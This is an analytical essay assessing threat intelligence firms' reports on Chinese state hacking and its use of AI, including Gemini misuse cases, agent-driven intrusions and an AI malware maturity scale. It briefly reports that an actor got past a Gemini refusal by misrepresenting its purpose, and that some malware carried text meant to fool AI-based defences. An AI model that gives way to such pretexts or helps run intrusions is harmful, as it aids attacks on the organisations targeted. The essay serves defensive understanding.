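# How private threat intelligence firms judge China's use of AI in hacking

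## What do the firms count when they report a surge in Chinese hacking?

Threat intelligence firms track hacking groups and sell or publish reports about them. Banks, telephone companies and governments buy this work to learn who might break into their networks, and how. Journalists and legislators quote it, largely because intelligence agencies publish little. Since 2025, several American firms have said that hacking they link to the Chinese state is more frequent and more skilful than before, and they increasingly describe it as assisted by AI. CrowdStrike, Recorded Future and Mandiant are among the most quoted, and each works from different evidence.

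CrowdStrike sells security software, called Falcon, that runs on customers' machines and sends the company records of their activity, known as telemetry. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives the volume as 7 trillion events a day, from which its hunting team, OverWatch, produces about 36,000 customer alerts a year. Recorded Future, which Mastercard bought in 2024, has a research team, the Insikt Group, that works mostly from outside the victims' networks. It reads published documents, such as Chinese procurement notices and military journals, and collects technical data on the servers that hackers use. Mandiant built its reputation on incident response, the investigation of a breach at the victim's request. Google bought it in 2022, and its analysts now belong to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which can also consult logs of how suspected hackers use Google's own AI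 model, Gemini. A break-in at a company that neither runs this software nor calls in these investigators may never be counted.

### From a cluster to a country

Analysts start with traces such as a piece of malicious code, the server it contacts, the hours the operator works and the kind of victim. When traces from several intrusions overlap enough, analysts group the intrusions into a cluster. In mid-2026 CrowdStrike was tracking more than 290 named groups and more than 150 clusters that had not met its standard for a name. It gives groups it links to China names ending in PANDA, such as VAPOR PANDA. Russian groups are BEARs, North Korean ones CHOLLIMAs, Iranian ones KITTENs and criminal ones SPIDERs. Other firms divide activity into groups differently. In August 2025, American and allied agencies issued a joint advisory on telecoms intrusions that listed Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA, RedMike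 and UNC5807 as industry names for activity that overlapped only partially with the agencies' own findings.

Attribution is the judgement about who carried out an intrusion, and firms usually attach a level of confidence to it. The common label "China-nexus" covers activity that a firm links to China's state or its interests, whether or not anyone has identified an agency. Much of the evidence is circumstantial. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) notes that the activity peaks during Chinese business hours and that the targets match the priorities of China's 14th Five-Year Plan. Groups also share tools. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) says that at least five Chinese groups now use KEYPLUG, malware once used by only one of them. This sharing makes it harder to tell which group was responsible, but probably doesn't make the country much harder to identify.

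The evidence is sometimes much better. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that between March and May 2026, OverWatch disrupted operations in which OVERCAST PANDA planted a backdoor on the unattended laptops of travellers inside China. Few actors besides the Chinese state seem able to do that repeatedly.

The Chinese government denies the accusations, and its foreign ministry routinely answers that China opposes hacking and that its accusers offer no proof. Volt Typhoon is a group accused of infiltrating American infrastructure, and in 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that American agencies and security companies had fabricated the group's link to China, in part to win budgets and contracts. The complaint about proof is partly fair, since readers of an annual report see a firm's conclusions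 and a few example cases but cannot inspect the telemetry. But evidence that the Chinese state employs hackers also comes from outside the firms. In February 2024 someone leaked the internal files of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor that sold hacking services to police and intelligence bodies, and in March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of its staff and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security. The denials therefore cast more doubt on particular cases and on the firms' counts than on whether the Chinese state employs hackers.

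### The growth figures

CrowdStrike's headline numbers on China measure the scale of hacking. Chinese hacking groups are usually called "sophisticated", which can mean at least three things: skill at getting into difficult places and staying unnoticed; scale and speed, which depend on staff and organisation; and, lately, use of AI. A group can have one of these qualities without the others. A ransomware gang running scripts that a chatbot wrote may be neither skilled nor stealthy, and a spy can stay in a network for two years without using a language model.

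CrowdStrike reported that China-nexus activity rose 150% from 2023 to 2024, with rises of 200% to 300% in financial services, media, manufacturing, and industrials and engineering. It also named seven new Chinese groups. For 2025, it reported a further rise of 38%, with rises of 85% in logistics, 30% in telecommunications and 20% in financial services. If the two series are comparable, activity in 2025 was about 3.45 times the 2023 level (2.5 × 1.38).

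CrowdStrike's two growth figures may not measure the same thing. The 150% rise for 2024 is "across all sectors on average", while the 38% rise for 2025 is in "overall" activity, and an average of sector growth rates can differ from the growth of the total. CrowdStrike adds that activity in the three sectors Chinese groups target most (government, technology and telecommunications) rose by only 50% in 2024. If those three made up half of all Chinese activity in 2023, the other half would have had to grow by 250% to lift the total by 150%. That is the middle of the range CrowdStrike gives for the sectors with the steepest rises, so it is implausible as an average for everything outside the top three. The 150% is more likely a plain mean of sector rates, in which a sector going from two intrusions to eight counts as much as all of government. The total would then have grown more slowly. If it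 grew by 50%, like the three big sectors, activity in 2025 would be about 2.1 times the 2023 level (1.5 × 1.38). If it grew by the full 150%, the multiple would be about 3.5 (2.5 × 1.38). The published figures don't support an estimate more precise than that range.

Neither annual report gives incident or intrusion counts for China, though CrowdStrike gives them for some other groups. It reports 304 incidents in 2024 for FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group whose members take remote jobs under false identities, and 198 intrusions in 2025 for the ransomware group PUNK SPIDER. The annual reports also don't give the number of customers or machines monitored, or correct for growth in either. If CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on more machines, its OverWatch threat hunters will find more intrusions even if the hackers have changed nothing. CrowdStrike partly attributes the rise in activity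 it identified on cloud services to its own hunting efforts. In 2025 it also extended OverWatch to data from other vendors' products.

Counting newly named groups has a similar problem, because analysts name a group only when they have gathered enough evidence, which may be long after it started work. CrowdStrike (2025), in the press release for its 2025 report, said the seven new groups were "fueling" the 150% surge. But by CrowdStrike's own later account, one of the seven, OPERATOR PANDA, had been targeting telecoms companies since 2021.

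The company's Threat Hunting Reports, which run from July to June, are even harder to compare from year to year. Editions up to 2025 covered only interactive intrusions, in which a person types commands inside the victim's network. The 2026 edition adds automated attacks. It shows overall growth of about 4%, against 27% the year before, and THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) rightly warns against plotting the two figures on one chart. CrowdStrike (2026) states in a methodology note that some statistics may cover only part of the twelve months.

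What CrowdStrike counts can differ even between documents about the same data. In a blog post on its 2025 hunting report, CrowdStrike (2025) described a 40% rise in intrusions by suspected China-nexus groups that specialise in cloud services. In the press release, CrowdStrike (2025) attributed 40% of the increase in cloud intrusions to China-linked groups, which is a different quantity. A larger discrepancy appeared in 2026. In June, when announcing a report on the theft of AI technology, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions into technology companies to China-nexus groups. In August, its hunting team attributed 59% of all intrusions in that sector to state-backed groups and 44% to the North Korean group FAMOUS CHOLLIMA alone, which leaves about a quarter of the state-backed total for China and everyone else. The June count probably left out North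 Koreans on company payrolls, which would explain why China ranked first in June and North Korea in August, though the two counts may also cover different periods.

### What the judgement of skill rests on

In its 2025 annual report, CrowdStrike wrote that China's cyber espionage had reached an "inflection point" in 2024. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's counter adversary operations, went further on a press call, saying the Chinese are "up there now with the best of the best", according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2025). The annual report attributes this progress mainly to decades of investment rather than to AI. That investment produced universities that train hackers, contractors that supply the army and the security ministries, and competitions that feed newly found software flaws to the state. As evidence, the report cites specialised groups such as LIMINAL PANDA, which knows telecoms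 networks well enough to move from one region to another through compromised operators.

The 2026 report gives more detail about method, mostly about attacks on edge devices, which are the firewalls, VPN gateways and similar equipment between an internal network and the internet. These often run no security software, keep poor logs and receive patches late. CrowdStrike found that when Chinese groups exploited a flaw during an intrusion in 2025, the target was an edge device 40% of the time. WARP PANDA entered American legal, technology and manufacturing companies this way and moved on to the systems that manage their virtual machines. In one case it stayed for 22 months, using its own malware, which hid its traffic and survived restarts. MURKY PANDA compromised IT service providers and used their trusted cloud connections to reach customers' email. This is good evidence of skill and stealth,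 and it does not depend on CrowdStrike's growth rates.

The evidence on zero-days is weaker. A zero-day is a software flaw that someone exploits before its maker has disclosed or fixed it, and CrowdStrike counted 42% more of them in 2025. That figure covers all attackers, and CrowdStrike doesn't give a separate one for China. The groups named in the zero-day chapter are Russian, Belarusian and criminal. CrowdStrike mentions China there only to say that the technique used in several attacks on network devices matched an established Chinese one.

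The speed with which Chinese groups exploit new flaws mostly demonstrates organisation. On 5 December 2025, VAULT PANDA and GENESIS PANDA began exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software that researchers had disclosed on 3 December. CrowdStrike gives the gap as two days in its annual report but as "within 24 hours" of disclosure in its hunting report. SiliconANGLE reports that working exploit code appeared on 4 December, so the shorter figure probably counts from then. Either way, the groups were quick to use a flaw that other people had found. CrowdStrike infers, with high confidence, that Chinese groups keep dedicated staff or other resources to watch for disclosures, which seems fair. But this speed is not unique to Chinese groups. In the first half of 2026, 88% of all the exploitation CrowdStrike saw of flaws with public exploit code came within 48 hours of the code's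 release, and CrowdStrike (2026) describes a Belarusian group that needed just over 20 hours in April.

### The AI figures

Two numbers have done the most to link the reported surge to AI. The older is a 442% rise in voice phishing, or vishing, in which a caller talks an employee into granting access. In its 2025 press release, CrowdStrike attributed the rise to AI-driven phishing and impersonation. The monthly detections in its report add up to 49 in the first half of 2024 and 266 in the second. The pages that present them do not mention AI. They describe people phoning employees and pretending to be the IT department, and criminals advertising for English-speaking callers. The three groups given as examples, CURLY SPIDER, CHATTY SPIDER and PLUMP SPIDER, are all criminal, and CrowdStrike places CHATTY SPIDER in Russia and PLUMP SPIDER in Brazil. The 442% rise therefore provides no evidence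 about China and little about AI.

The other number is an 89% rise in 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", across all countries and motives. It appears to include every attack by any group known to have used AI at some stage, whether or not AI played a part in that attack. For one such group, PUNK SPIDER, CrowdStrike's chart of AI threats shows a 134% rise, the same growth it reports elsewhere for all of the group's intrusions. CrowdStrike does not compare these groups with groups that did not use AI, so the figure cannot show that AI caused the growth.

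Neither annual report names a PANDA as a user of AI. The 2025 edition mentions Green Cicada, a propaganda network of more than 5,000 fake accounts on X that other researchers had tied to entities in China, but it involved no intrusion. The four groups in the 2026 chart are FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, PUNK SPIDER, the Russian group FANCY BEAR and the criminal group RENAISSANCE SPIDER. China appears in a single sentence, about intelligence services that used AI to create credible consulting firms as a lure for former American officials. Elsewhere in the report, CrowdStrike mentions operations in which Anthropic's Claude Code worked with minimal human oversight. That fits a campaign that Anthropic had attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025, but CrowdStrike names no country there. In its 2025 hunting report, CrowdStrike likewise illustrated state use of AI with North Korean, Russian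 and Iranian groups, and in the 2026 edition it called FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's use the most advanced.

The lack of reported AI use by the PANDAs, CrowdStrike's name for Chinese groups, is weak evidence that they don't use it. The company's Falcon software records the commands that run on a victim's machine, and a command looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Analysts have to infer a model's help from quirks such as oddly formatted comments in a script, which a careful hacker can delete. CrowdStrike acknowledged in 2025 that it had limited direct visibility into how attackers use language models. If Chinese groups are as stealthy as the company believes, its telemetry would be most likely to miss AI use by those groups.

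The publicity for the 2026 hunting report claimed more than this evidence supports. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) cited Chinese exploitation within 24 hours as part of its case that AI had become an operational capability. On its blog, the company said that fast exploitation predates frontier AI models, though it expected those models to speed it up further. Another prominent statistic is that AI agents (language models connected to tools) now trigger 2.5 times as many detection leads as people do. This does not measure attacker activity, because many of the agents presumably belong to customers. CrowdStrike's concern on the blog is that hunters must now tell malicious activity apart from expected AI behaviour.

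### Who sells, and who is missing

CrowdStrike sells defences against the threats it describes, which gives it a commercial reason to overstate them. Its 2026 annual report opens with its chief executive's warning that defenders must operate "at machine speed" and ends with a section on products that would let them do so. The company's general justification, given when it released the report, is that understanding adversaries is the most effective way to defend against them (CrowdStrike, 2026). The restraint its analysts often show in the body of the reports is a better answer to the suspicion of bias. They judge that AI so far mainly improves established techniques, that attackers have not adopted agents at scale, and that a piece of FANCY BEAR malware with a built-in language model worked no better than ordinary malware. Customers who pay for intelligence also have reason to complain about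 false alarms. The commercial influence shows most in the press releases and forewords, which recast vishing as AI-driven and a one-day head start as a sign of AI. It makes sense to trust the case studies most, then the percentages, and the wording around the percentages least.

The reports also lack a comparison with the United States. The naming tables in both annual reports assign animals to Russia, Iran, India, Vietnam, South Korea, Georgia and Colombia, among others, but not to the United States, and CrowdStrike doesn't explain the omission. The omission may be partly innocent, because CrowdStrike's view is heavily North American (almost 54% of the technology intrusions in the 2026 hunting report hit that region), and American agencies have little cause to break into American companies. Patriotism, government contracts and the law may also contribute. Much of what the public knows about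 American operations comes from leaks, from the Russian firm Kaspersky, which described the so-called Equation Group in 2015, and from Chinese companies and agencies with their own reasons to publish. CrowdStrike's reports can support the claim that Chinese groups have improved over time, and they allow a rough comparison with Russia or North Korea. But Meyers's ranking of China with "the best of the best" includes at least one country whose operations CrowdStrike does not publicly track.

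## How advanced do the firms think China's own AI is?

Telemetry from victims' machines reveals little about whether Chinese hackers use AI, so some firms have instead assessed how good the AI is that those hackers could be using. One firm puts Chinese models a few months behind American ones, another says China is stealing AI it cannot build, and a third thinks China could overtake the West. These assessments conflict much less when models and chips are considered separately.

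### How far behind are the models?

The most detailed estimate comes from Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). In May 2025 the firm's analysts judged that Chinese generative models were likely three to six months behind American ones, and that the gap was narrowing. They relied mainly on Elo scores, which rise when a model's answers win head-to-head comparisons. These scores measure general usefulness and are only weak evidence of hacking ability.

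The study also compares the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, computing power and diffusion (how widely the technology is adopted across the economy). It finds no area in which China clearly leads. Private investment is far larger in the United States, although Chinese government bodies together probably spend more than American ones. Chinese factories struggle to make the most advanced chips and probably can't meet demand for the ones that AI needs. But China has a deep research base, and its companies often publish their models, which speeds adoption. Researchers at Tsinghua University alone contributed to 643 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from 2021 to 2024. Recorded Future concluded that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030, the Chinese government's target date, but would probably be a close second and might be ahead at times or in some sectors.

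In late 2026 the gap in general ability is at the short end of that range. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is the strongest open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it without the developer seeing how they use it. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). These estimates use different tests from the 2025 study, so they don't establish that the gap has narrowed. Models also improve faster now than in 2025, so three months probably represents a larger difference in ability than it did then.

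The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

### Stealing what it "can't build"

CrowdStrike published its *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* in June 2026, with a press release headlined with the claim that China steals AI capabilities "it can't build". The first sentence of the release makes a weaker claim, that Chinese groups cannot build these capabilities "fast enough on their own". On its blog, CrowdStrike is more cautious still, calling AI "likely a high-value target" because Beijing wants technological self-sufficiency.

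People around the world are building on Chinese AI models, so the headline is wrong about models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The headline would be easier to defend if it were about advanced chips.

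The figures behind it also cover much more than AI. CrowdStrike attributes to China-nexus groups 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions into the whole technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026. *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, says that the sector includes hardware, semiconductors, software, and IT services and consulting, and that CrowdStrike named no victims. A break-in at an email provider therefore counts the same as one at an AI laboratory. CrowdStrike says that SUNRISE PANDA targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications, which has no obvious connection with AI. Another motive, according to a passage of the report quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is that technology companies provide a way into their customers' networks. Some unknown share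 of the 58% must be espionage of these more traditional kinds.

It is also unclear what the 58% is a percentage of. CrowdStrike attributes 47% of state-sponsored interactive intrusions in the same sector to the North Korean group FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. Yet the podcast note for CrowdStrike's *China Targets Technology to Steal AI Capabilities It Can’t Build* also describes the Chinese 58% as "interactive" intrusions, probably by mistake, since the press release and the blog both use "targeted".

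The other prominent number comes from MURKY PANDA's campaign of password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. CrowdStrike says in its press release that the campaign "impacted" more than 340 US-based entities. On its blog, it says the organisations were "primarily" American and came from many sectors, with technology among the worst affected. It doesn't say in either place how many were actually breached or whether the group took anything related to AI. The campaign is therefore good evidence of the scale of the hacking but offers hardly any evidence about China's ability to build AI.

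CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers treats the theft as a sign of both weakness and ambition. In the release he says that China uses cyberespionage "to try to close the AI innovation gap", and according to Claims Journal, he told Reuters that China intends to achieve global dominance by 2030. If weakness were the main motive, the hackers should concentrate on chips, where China is furthest behind. There is some sign of this in *APT Activity Report April 2026* (2026), from the Slovak security company ESET, which describes a cluster of China-aligned activity against Taiwan's semiconductor industry between April and September 2026. But ESET considers this activity consistent with long-running Chinese priorities. Chinese groups were stealing industrial secrets well before language models existed, and they would presumably continue if the AI gap closed.

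The type of technology stolen also matters. A model stolen from a rival three months ahead is soon obsolete, though the methods used to train it may be worth more, while knowledge of chipmaking stays useful for years. Thefts of chip technology would therefore be better evidence of weakness than thefts of models, which could simply show that China is in a hurry. Even a country that is close behind has plenty of reason to steal. In a 2025 study, Recorded Future put China's models only months behind, but still predicted that China was almost certain to keep using economic espionage. Theft is compatible with both a small gap and a large one, so we can't infer the size of the gap from CrowdStrike's intrusion figures.

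Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, might provide more direct evidence of dependence on American AI. Claims Journal reports that in April 2026 the White House accused China-based entities of doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation doesn't require breaking into a network, so CrowdStrike's count of intrusions wouldn't include it. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed CrowdStrike's report.

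TrendAI, the enterprise business of the security company Trend Micro, has the highest opinion of Chinese AI among the firms. Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord (2026), in *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025*, call China the "Full-Stack Anchor" because it has its own chips, models and power supply. (APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group.) They think China is the only country that could sustain a large AI race against the United States, even under sanctions, and that it might match or exceed what Western investment produces. They cite DeepSeek's efficient models and China's power grid. This evidence is about industrial policy and does not draw on what TrendAI sees on its customers' machines. Three months later, TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) described China's AI effort as rich in energy but "constrained on chips", which is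 close to Recorded Future's position.

Lee and colleagues also expect Russian and North Korean hacking groups to depend on other people's AI platforms, and Chinese groups to become adept with domestic ones. TrendAI has since devoted a study, *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats*, to the link between a state's AI industry and its hackers. The link is plausible, but having good domestic models doesn't guarantee that a state's spies will use them well.

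### What military paperwork can show

*Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 Recorded Future study (Haver, 2025), looked for evidence that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), was using generative AI in intelligence work. It drew on military newspapers, academic papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity. It states without qualification that the PLA "has demonstrated" interest and has designed systems. It is less certain about adoption, judging that the PLA and the defence industry have "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence tasks and have "likely" bought generative AI for this purpose. How far the PLA will integrate the technology, and how well it will work, "remains unclear".

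In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and civilian universities described adapting Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to analyse open-source intelligence (information from public sources). Later that year, an institute belonging to Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, applied for a patent on a more ambitious system. It would train a Chinese model on public sources, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical data, and would supposedly help at every stage from planning to evaluation.

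There is less evidence of purchases. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely cases of the military or defence industry buying it, or trying to, for intelligence. One buyer wanted a model to process internet data and write reports, another wanted early warning of infectious disease, and a shipbuilding research institute wanted tools to prepare documents for a model. Fifteen other projects were plausible, but the records were too vague to confirm them. The records also contain more than 150 references to DeepSeek, mostly from March to May 2025. Some of these point to the same document, and it is unclear from them whether anyone used the models for intelligence.

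Haver judges that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence, based on claims by a contractor, the Chinese data company TRS. TRS says it built a model for open-source intelligence on top of DeepSeek's, and its 2024 annual report suggests that the customers include "multiple defense departments" and two military universities. The judgement is reasonable, but it relies on a seller's word, and a university may buy a tool for teaching or research. The study warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work, and it doesn't test their technical claims.

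Some PLA authors have doubts too. The June 2024 paper warned that language models invent facts too often to be used directly in open-source intelligence. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that foreign competitors could use generative AI to make fake technical documents and deepfakes that would mislead Chinese analysts. The PLA has good reason to fear this because it collects much of its intelligence from the open internet. Haver points out that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to Western analysts.

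Documents like these show what an organisation wants and, less often, what it pays for. A patent needn't describe a working product, and a tender doesn't show that anyone used the system after delivery. These documents are even weaker evidence about hacking. All three likely purchases were for collecting or processing information, and a unit that breaks into foreign networks is unlikely to advertise for its tools. American indictments also tie much of China's hacking to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency that a study of the PLA would not cover. Another Recorded Future paper, *Emerging AI Threats*, has the same limitation. Its two examples of Chinese actors adapting commercial AI are a tool for monitoring social media and a military patent for "cognitive warfare", or influencing what people believe.

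### A scale for AI malware

Recorded Future's *AI Malware* deals with hacking directly. It proposes a five-level scale, the AI Malware Maturity Model (AIM3), and uses it to rate eleven publicly reported cases from 2023 to late 2025. The firm counts software as AI malware if its development or its behaviour on the victim's machine depends on generative AI.

| Level | What attackers do with AI | Cases (Chinese link in brackets) |
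|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Build prototypes and demonstrations | MalTerminal, PROMPTFLUX, PromptLock |
| 2. Adopting | Speed up familiar work, such as phishing emails, research on targets and coding | FRUITSHELL, a tampered Amazon Q extension, OSSTUN (state-sponsored group) |
| 3. Optimizing | Make AI part of the attack itself, for example by having it generate commands | Lamehug, HexStrike-AI, S1ngularity, Villager (Chinese developer) |
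| 4. Transforming | Run operations designed around AI agents, with a human still involved | The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 (state-sponsored group) |
| 5. Scaling | Let agents run whole campaigns without human oversight | None |

Three of the eleven cases have a Chinese connection, including the only one at level 4, but some are better evidence about Chinese state hackers than others. Google saw RedGolf, a state-sponsored group also known as APT41, using Gemini to develop OSSTUN, a system for controlling compromised machines. Villager is a security testing framework that connects DeepSeek to standard hacking tools. Its developer is based in China, but Recorded Future doesn't attribute any state intrusion to it.

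Recorded Future thought headlines had overstated the evidence. Four reports between July and November 2025 each announced some kind of first, but PromptLock, described as the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to come from an academic paper. Other reports were based on experiments or described more autonomy than outsiders could verify. None of the known malware samples brought its own AI model onto the victim's machine. The firm concluded that AI was speeding up existing methods and had not yet created new ones.

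That correction was sensible, but the scale has its own problems. The firm puts FRUITSHELL at level 2 because it contains text meant to fool AI-based defences, which a person could write without help from AI. The firm also calls the level 4 case "highly contested", citing critics who noted that humans still handled about 10% of the work. That objection rules out level 5 but not level 4, which by definition has a human in the loop. Finally, the levels measure how much of the work AI does, not how much damage a group can cause, so a skilled group at level 2 may well be more dangerous than a clumsy one at level 4.

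Recorded Future's view had already begun to change by the end of 2025. *Emerging AI Threats* said that the frontier models of the time could not fully automate complex operations. It is probably the older of the two papers, since it discusses Lamehug but not the Anthropic case. In *AI Malware*, Recorded Future still found no verified case at level 5 but expected attackers to hand more of the coordination to AI.

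Newer cases have made the list of eleven out of date. TrendAI reports that in the first half of 2026 Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group, used generative AI to improve a publicly available exploit, and that Earth Naga developed malware by prompting a model repeatedly and left the model's replies in the code. In a third case, an intruder used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against an organisation in Thailand. The agent explored the internal network, tried to exploit machines on it and collected credentials. This would probably count as level 4. TrendAI says the intruder was "possibly" the group it calls Earth Lamia, so the case is weaker evidence about China than about what agents can do.

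These cases only partly support TrendAI's forecast about domestic tools. Earth Krahang had installed a coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but the intruder in Thailand chose an American agent. RedGolf used Gemini, and the PLA's researchers worked with Llama. A hacker who can use American models doesn't have to wait for Chinese ones to catch up, so the gap between the two countries' models is a weaker guide to China's hacking abilities than it seems.

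OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* summarises findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that many Chinese state-linked groups now use AI, mostly open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3. TeamT5 says the groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI for routine tasks and malware development, though the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. It also says that researchers can't always identify which model a group used. Developers can spot and report misuse when hackers use Claude or Gemini through the developer's own service, but no developer can do this when a group runs DeepSeek on its own servers. The publicly known cases therefore probably make Chinese hackers look more dependent on American AI than they are.

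## What have Mandiant and Google seen Chinese hackers do with AI?

Google can see how hackers use AI through both its Gemini logs and Mandiant's investigations of breaches. CrowdStrike mostly sees evidence from victims, while Anthropic and OpenAI have logs from their own models but no comparable business investigating breaches. A series of Google reports that began in January 2025 combines both kinds of evidence and contains much of the public detail on how individual Chinese groups use AI.

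The combination works best when a request to Gemini matches a later attack. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in its February 2026 edition, reports that UNC6418, a group that nobody has tied to a country, used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. (UNC is Google's prefix for clusters it has not yet matched to a known group.) Soon afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. The November 2025 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. For Chinese groups, the published links between requests and intrusions are less direct.

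### From productivity aid to "industrial-scale" use

In January 2025, Google reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* that Chinese groups were using Gemini for reconnaissance, for writing and fixing code, and for advice on getting deeper into networks they had already entered. Google judged that AI made hackers more productive without giving them new abilities.

The November 2025 report opens with a much bolder verdict, that attackers had entered "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Google based this on malware that calls a language model while it runs. Neither of the report's two main Chinese cases involved such malware, and Google described one of them as productivity rather than novel capability, as in January.

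In that case, a suspected China-nexus actor consulted Gemini at nearly every stage of an intrusion, from researching targets and phishing to moving between machines and getting data out. It also asked for help with systems it did not know well, such as cloud services and the software that manages virtual machines. The actor had access tokens for Amazon's cloud service and asked how to use them, so it was probably working on a real victim rather than practising. Google's verdict seems to slightly understate how much Gemini helped. A hacker who can get quick help with unfamiliar systems can attack more kinds of victim, even if everything Gemini explained was already in public manuals.

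The other Chinese actor used Gemini to write phishing lures, set up infrastructure and develop tools for extracting data. When Gemini refused to look for weaknesses in a system the actor had already compromised, the actor misrepresented its purpose and got some help. Google says it has since strengthened the model's safeguards.

Other researchers thought the claims about malware were overstated. Ars Technica reported in November 2025 that ordinary defences could easily detect the five samples Google had described, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont told the site that they showed how slowly this kind of threat was developing. Recorded Future later made a similar complaint about the headlines. Google had already conceded part of the point by labelling two of the five "experimental" and saying that one of them could not yet compromise a victim's device. In February 2026, it described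 such malware as an early indicator and said it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts". The criticism doesn't affect the Chinese cases, because Google tied one of the five samples to a Russian military group and none to China. Its evidence on China came from hackers' use of Gemini, and the main doubt there is whether Gemini's answers helped them.

The February report covers the last quarter of 2025 and describes four Chinese groups. TEMP.Hex used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on individuals, including people in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google did not see the group target anyone as a direct result of this research, but the group soon included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign. The timing is consistent with AI having helped choose the victims, but it doesn't show that Gemini changed anything, because a group already planning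 a campaign in Pakistan would have researched people there with or without AI.

APT31 worked at a slightly later stage, looking for ways into its targets' systems. It had Gemini analyse vulnerabilities and draft testing plans against specific American targets, and in one case said it was trying out HexStrike, which lets a language model operate standard security-testing tools. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week, mostly to fix code and do research, and tried to build an AI tool for auditing code. Someone, probably APT41 (Recorded Future's RedGolf), repeatedly gave Gemini the instruction pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples, as many ordinary programmers do.

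In February, Google concluded that no state-backed group had achieved "breakthrough capabilities" and wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use the kind of autonomous agents that one tool advertised. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude Code do most of the work. Both statements can be true, because each company mainly sees what happens on its own model. But anyone relying on Google's reports alone would have thought Chinese hackers started using agents later than they did.

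Google's verdict had changed by the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes a move from early experiments to the "industrial-scale application of generative models". According to Google, groups linked to China and North Korea are particularly interested in using AI to find software flaws. UNC2814, for example, asked Gemini to help examine the software of TP-Link devices and implementations of a file transfer protocol. Google does not report any flaw found through this research. If AI does help Chinese groups find new flaws in routers, it will strengthen something they already do well, since CrowdStrike's best evidence of Chinese skill also concerns edge devices.

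APT27 used Gemini for a different stage, preparing the infrastructure for intrusions. Gemini sped up work on an application for managing a fleet of devices, probably a relay network that hides where an intrusion comes from. Google inferred this from the code, which allowed traffic to pass through three relays where an ordinary VPN typically uses one, and which listed routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices as supported equipment. The code is fairly strong evidence of the tool's purpose but weaker evidence of AI's contribution, because Chinese groups were running relay networks before they had language models.

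In the most advanced Chinese case in the May report, a suspected China-nexus actor used two agent frameworks, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a running record of the target's exposed systems and used it to choose its next tool, while Strix's agents looked for vulnerabilities and checked them. A human had presumably picked the targets and set up the tools. These agents carried out the steps themselves, whereas in APT31's case Gemini had mostly analysed results and suggested tests. The activity was all reconnaissance and attempts to find a way in, and Google doesn't report that the actor succeeded.

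These cases show wider use of AI by Chinese groups, but not use on an "industrial" scale. The report's best example of scale is APT45, a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. The report also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI, but it came from criminals whom Google did not describe as Chinese. They planned to use it on a mass scale against a popular tool for administering computer systems, and Google may have stopped them by alerting the tool's maker. The exploit got around two-factor authentication but worked only for someone who already had valid login details. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, but it did not think the model was Gemini. The case makes it more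 plausible that Chinese groups could do the same, though it doesn't show that any had.

### A model inside the victim's cloud

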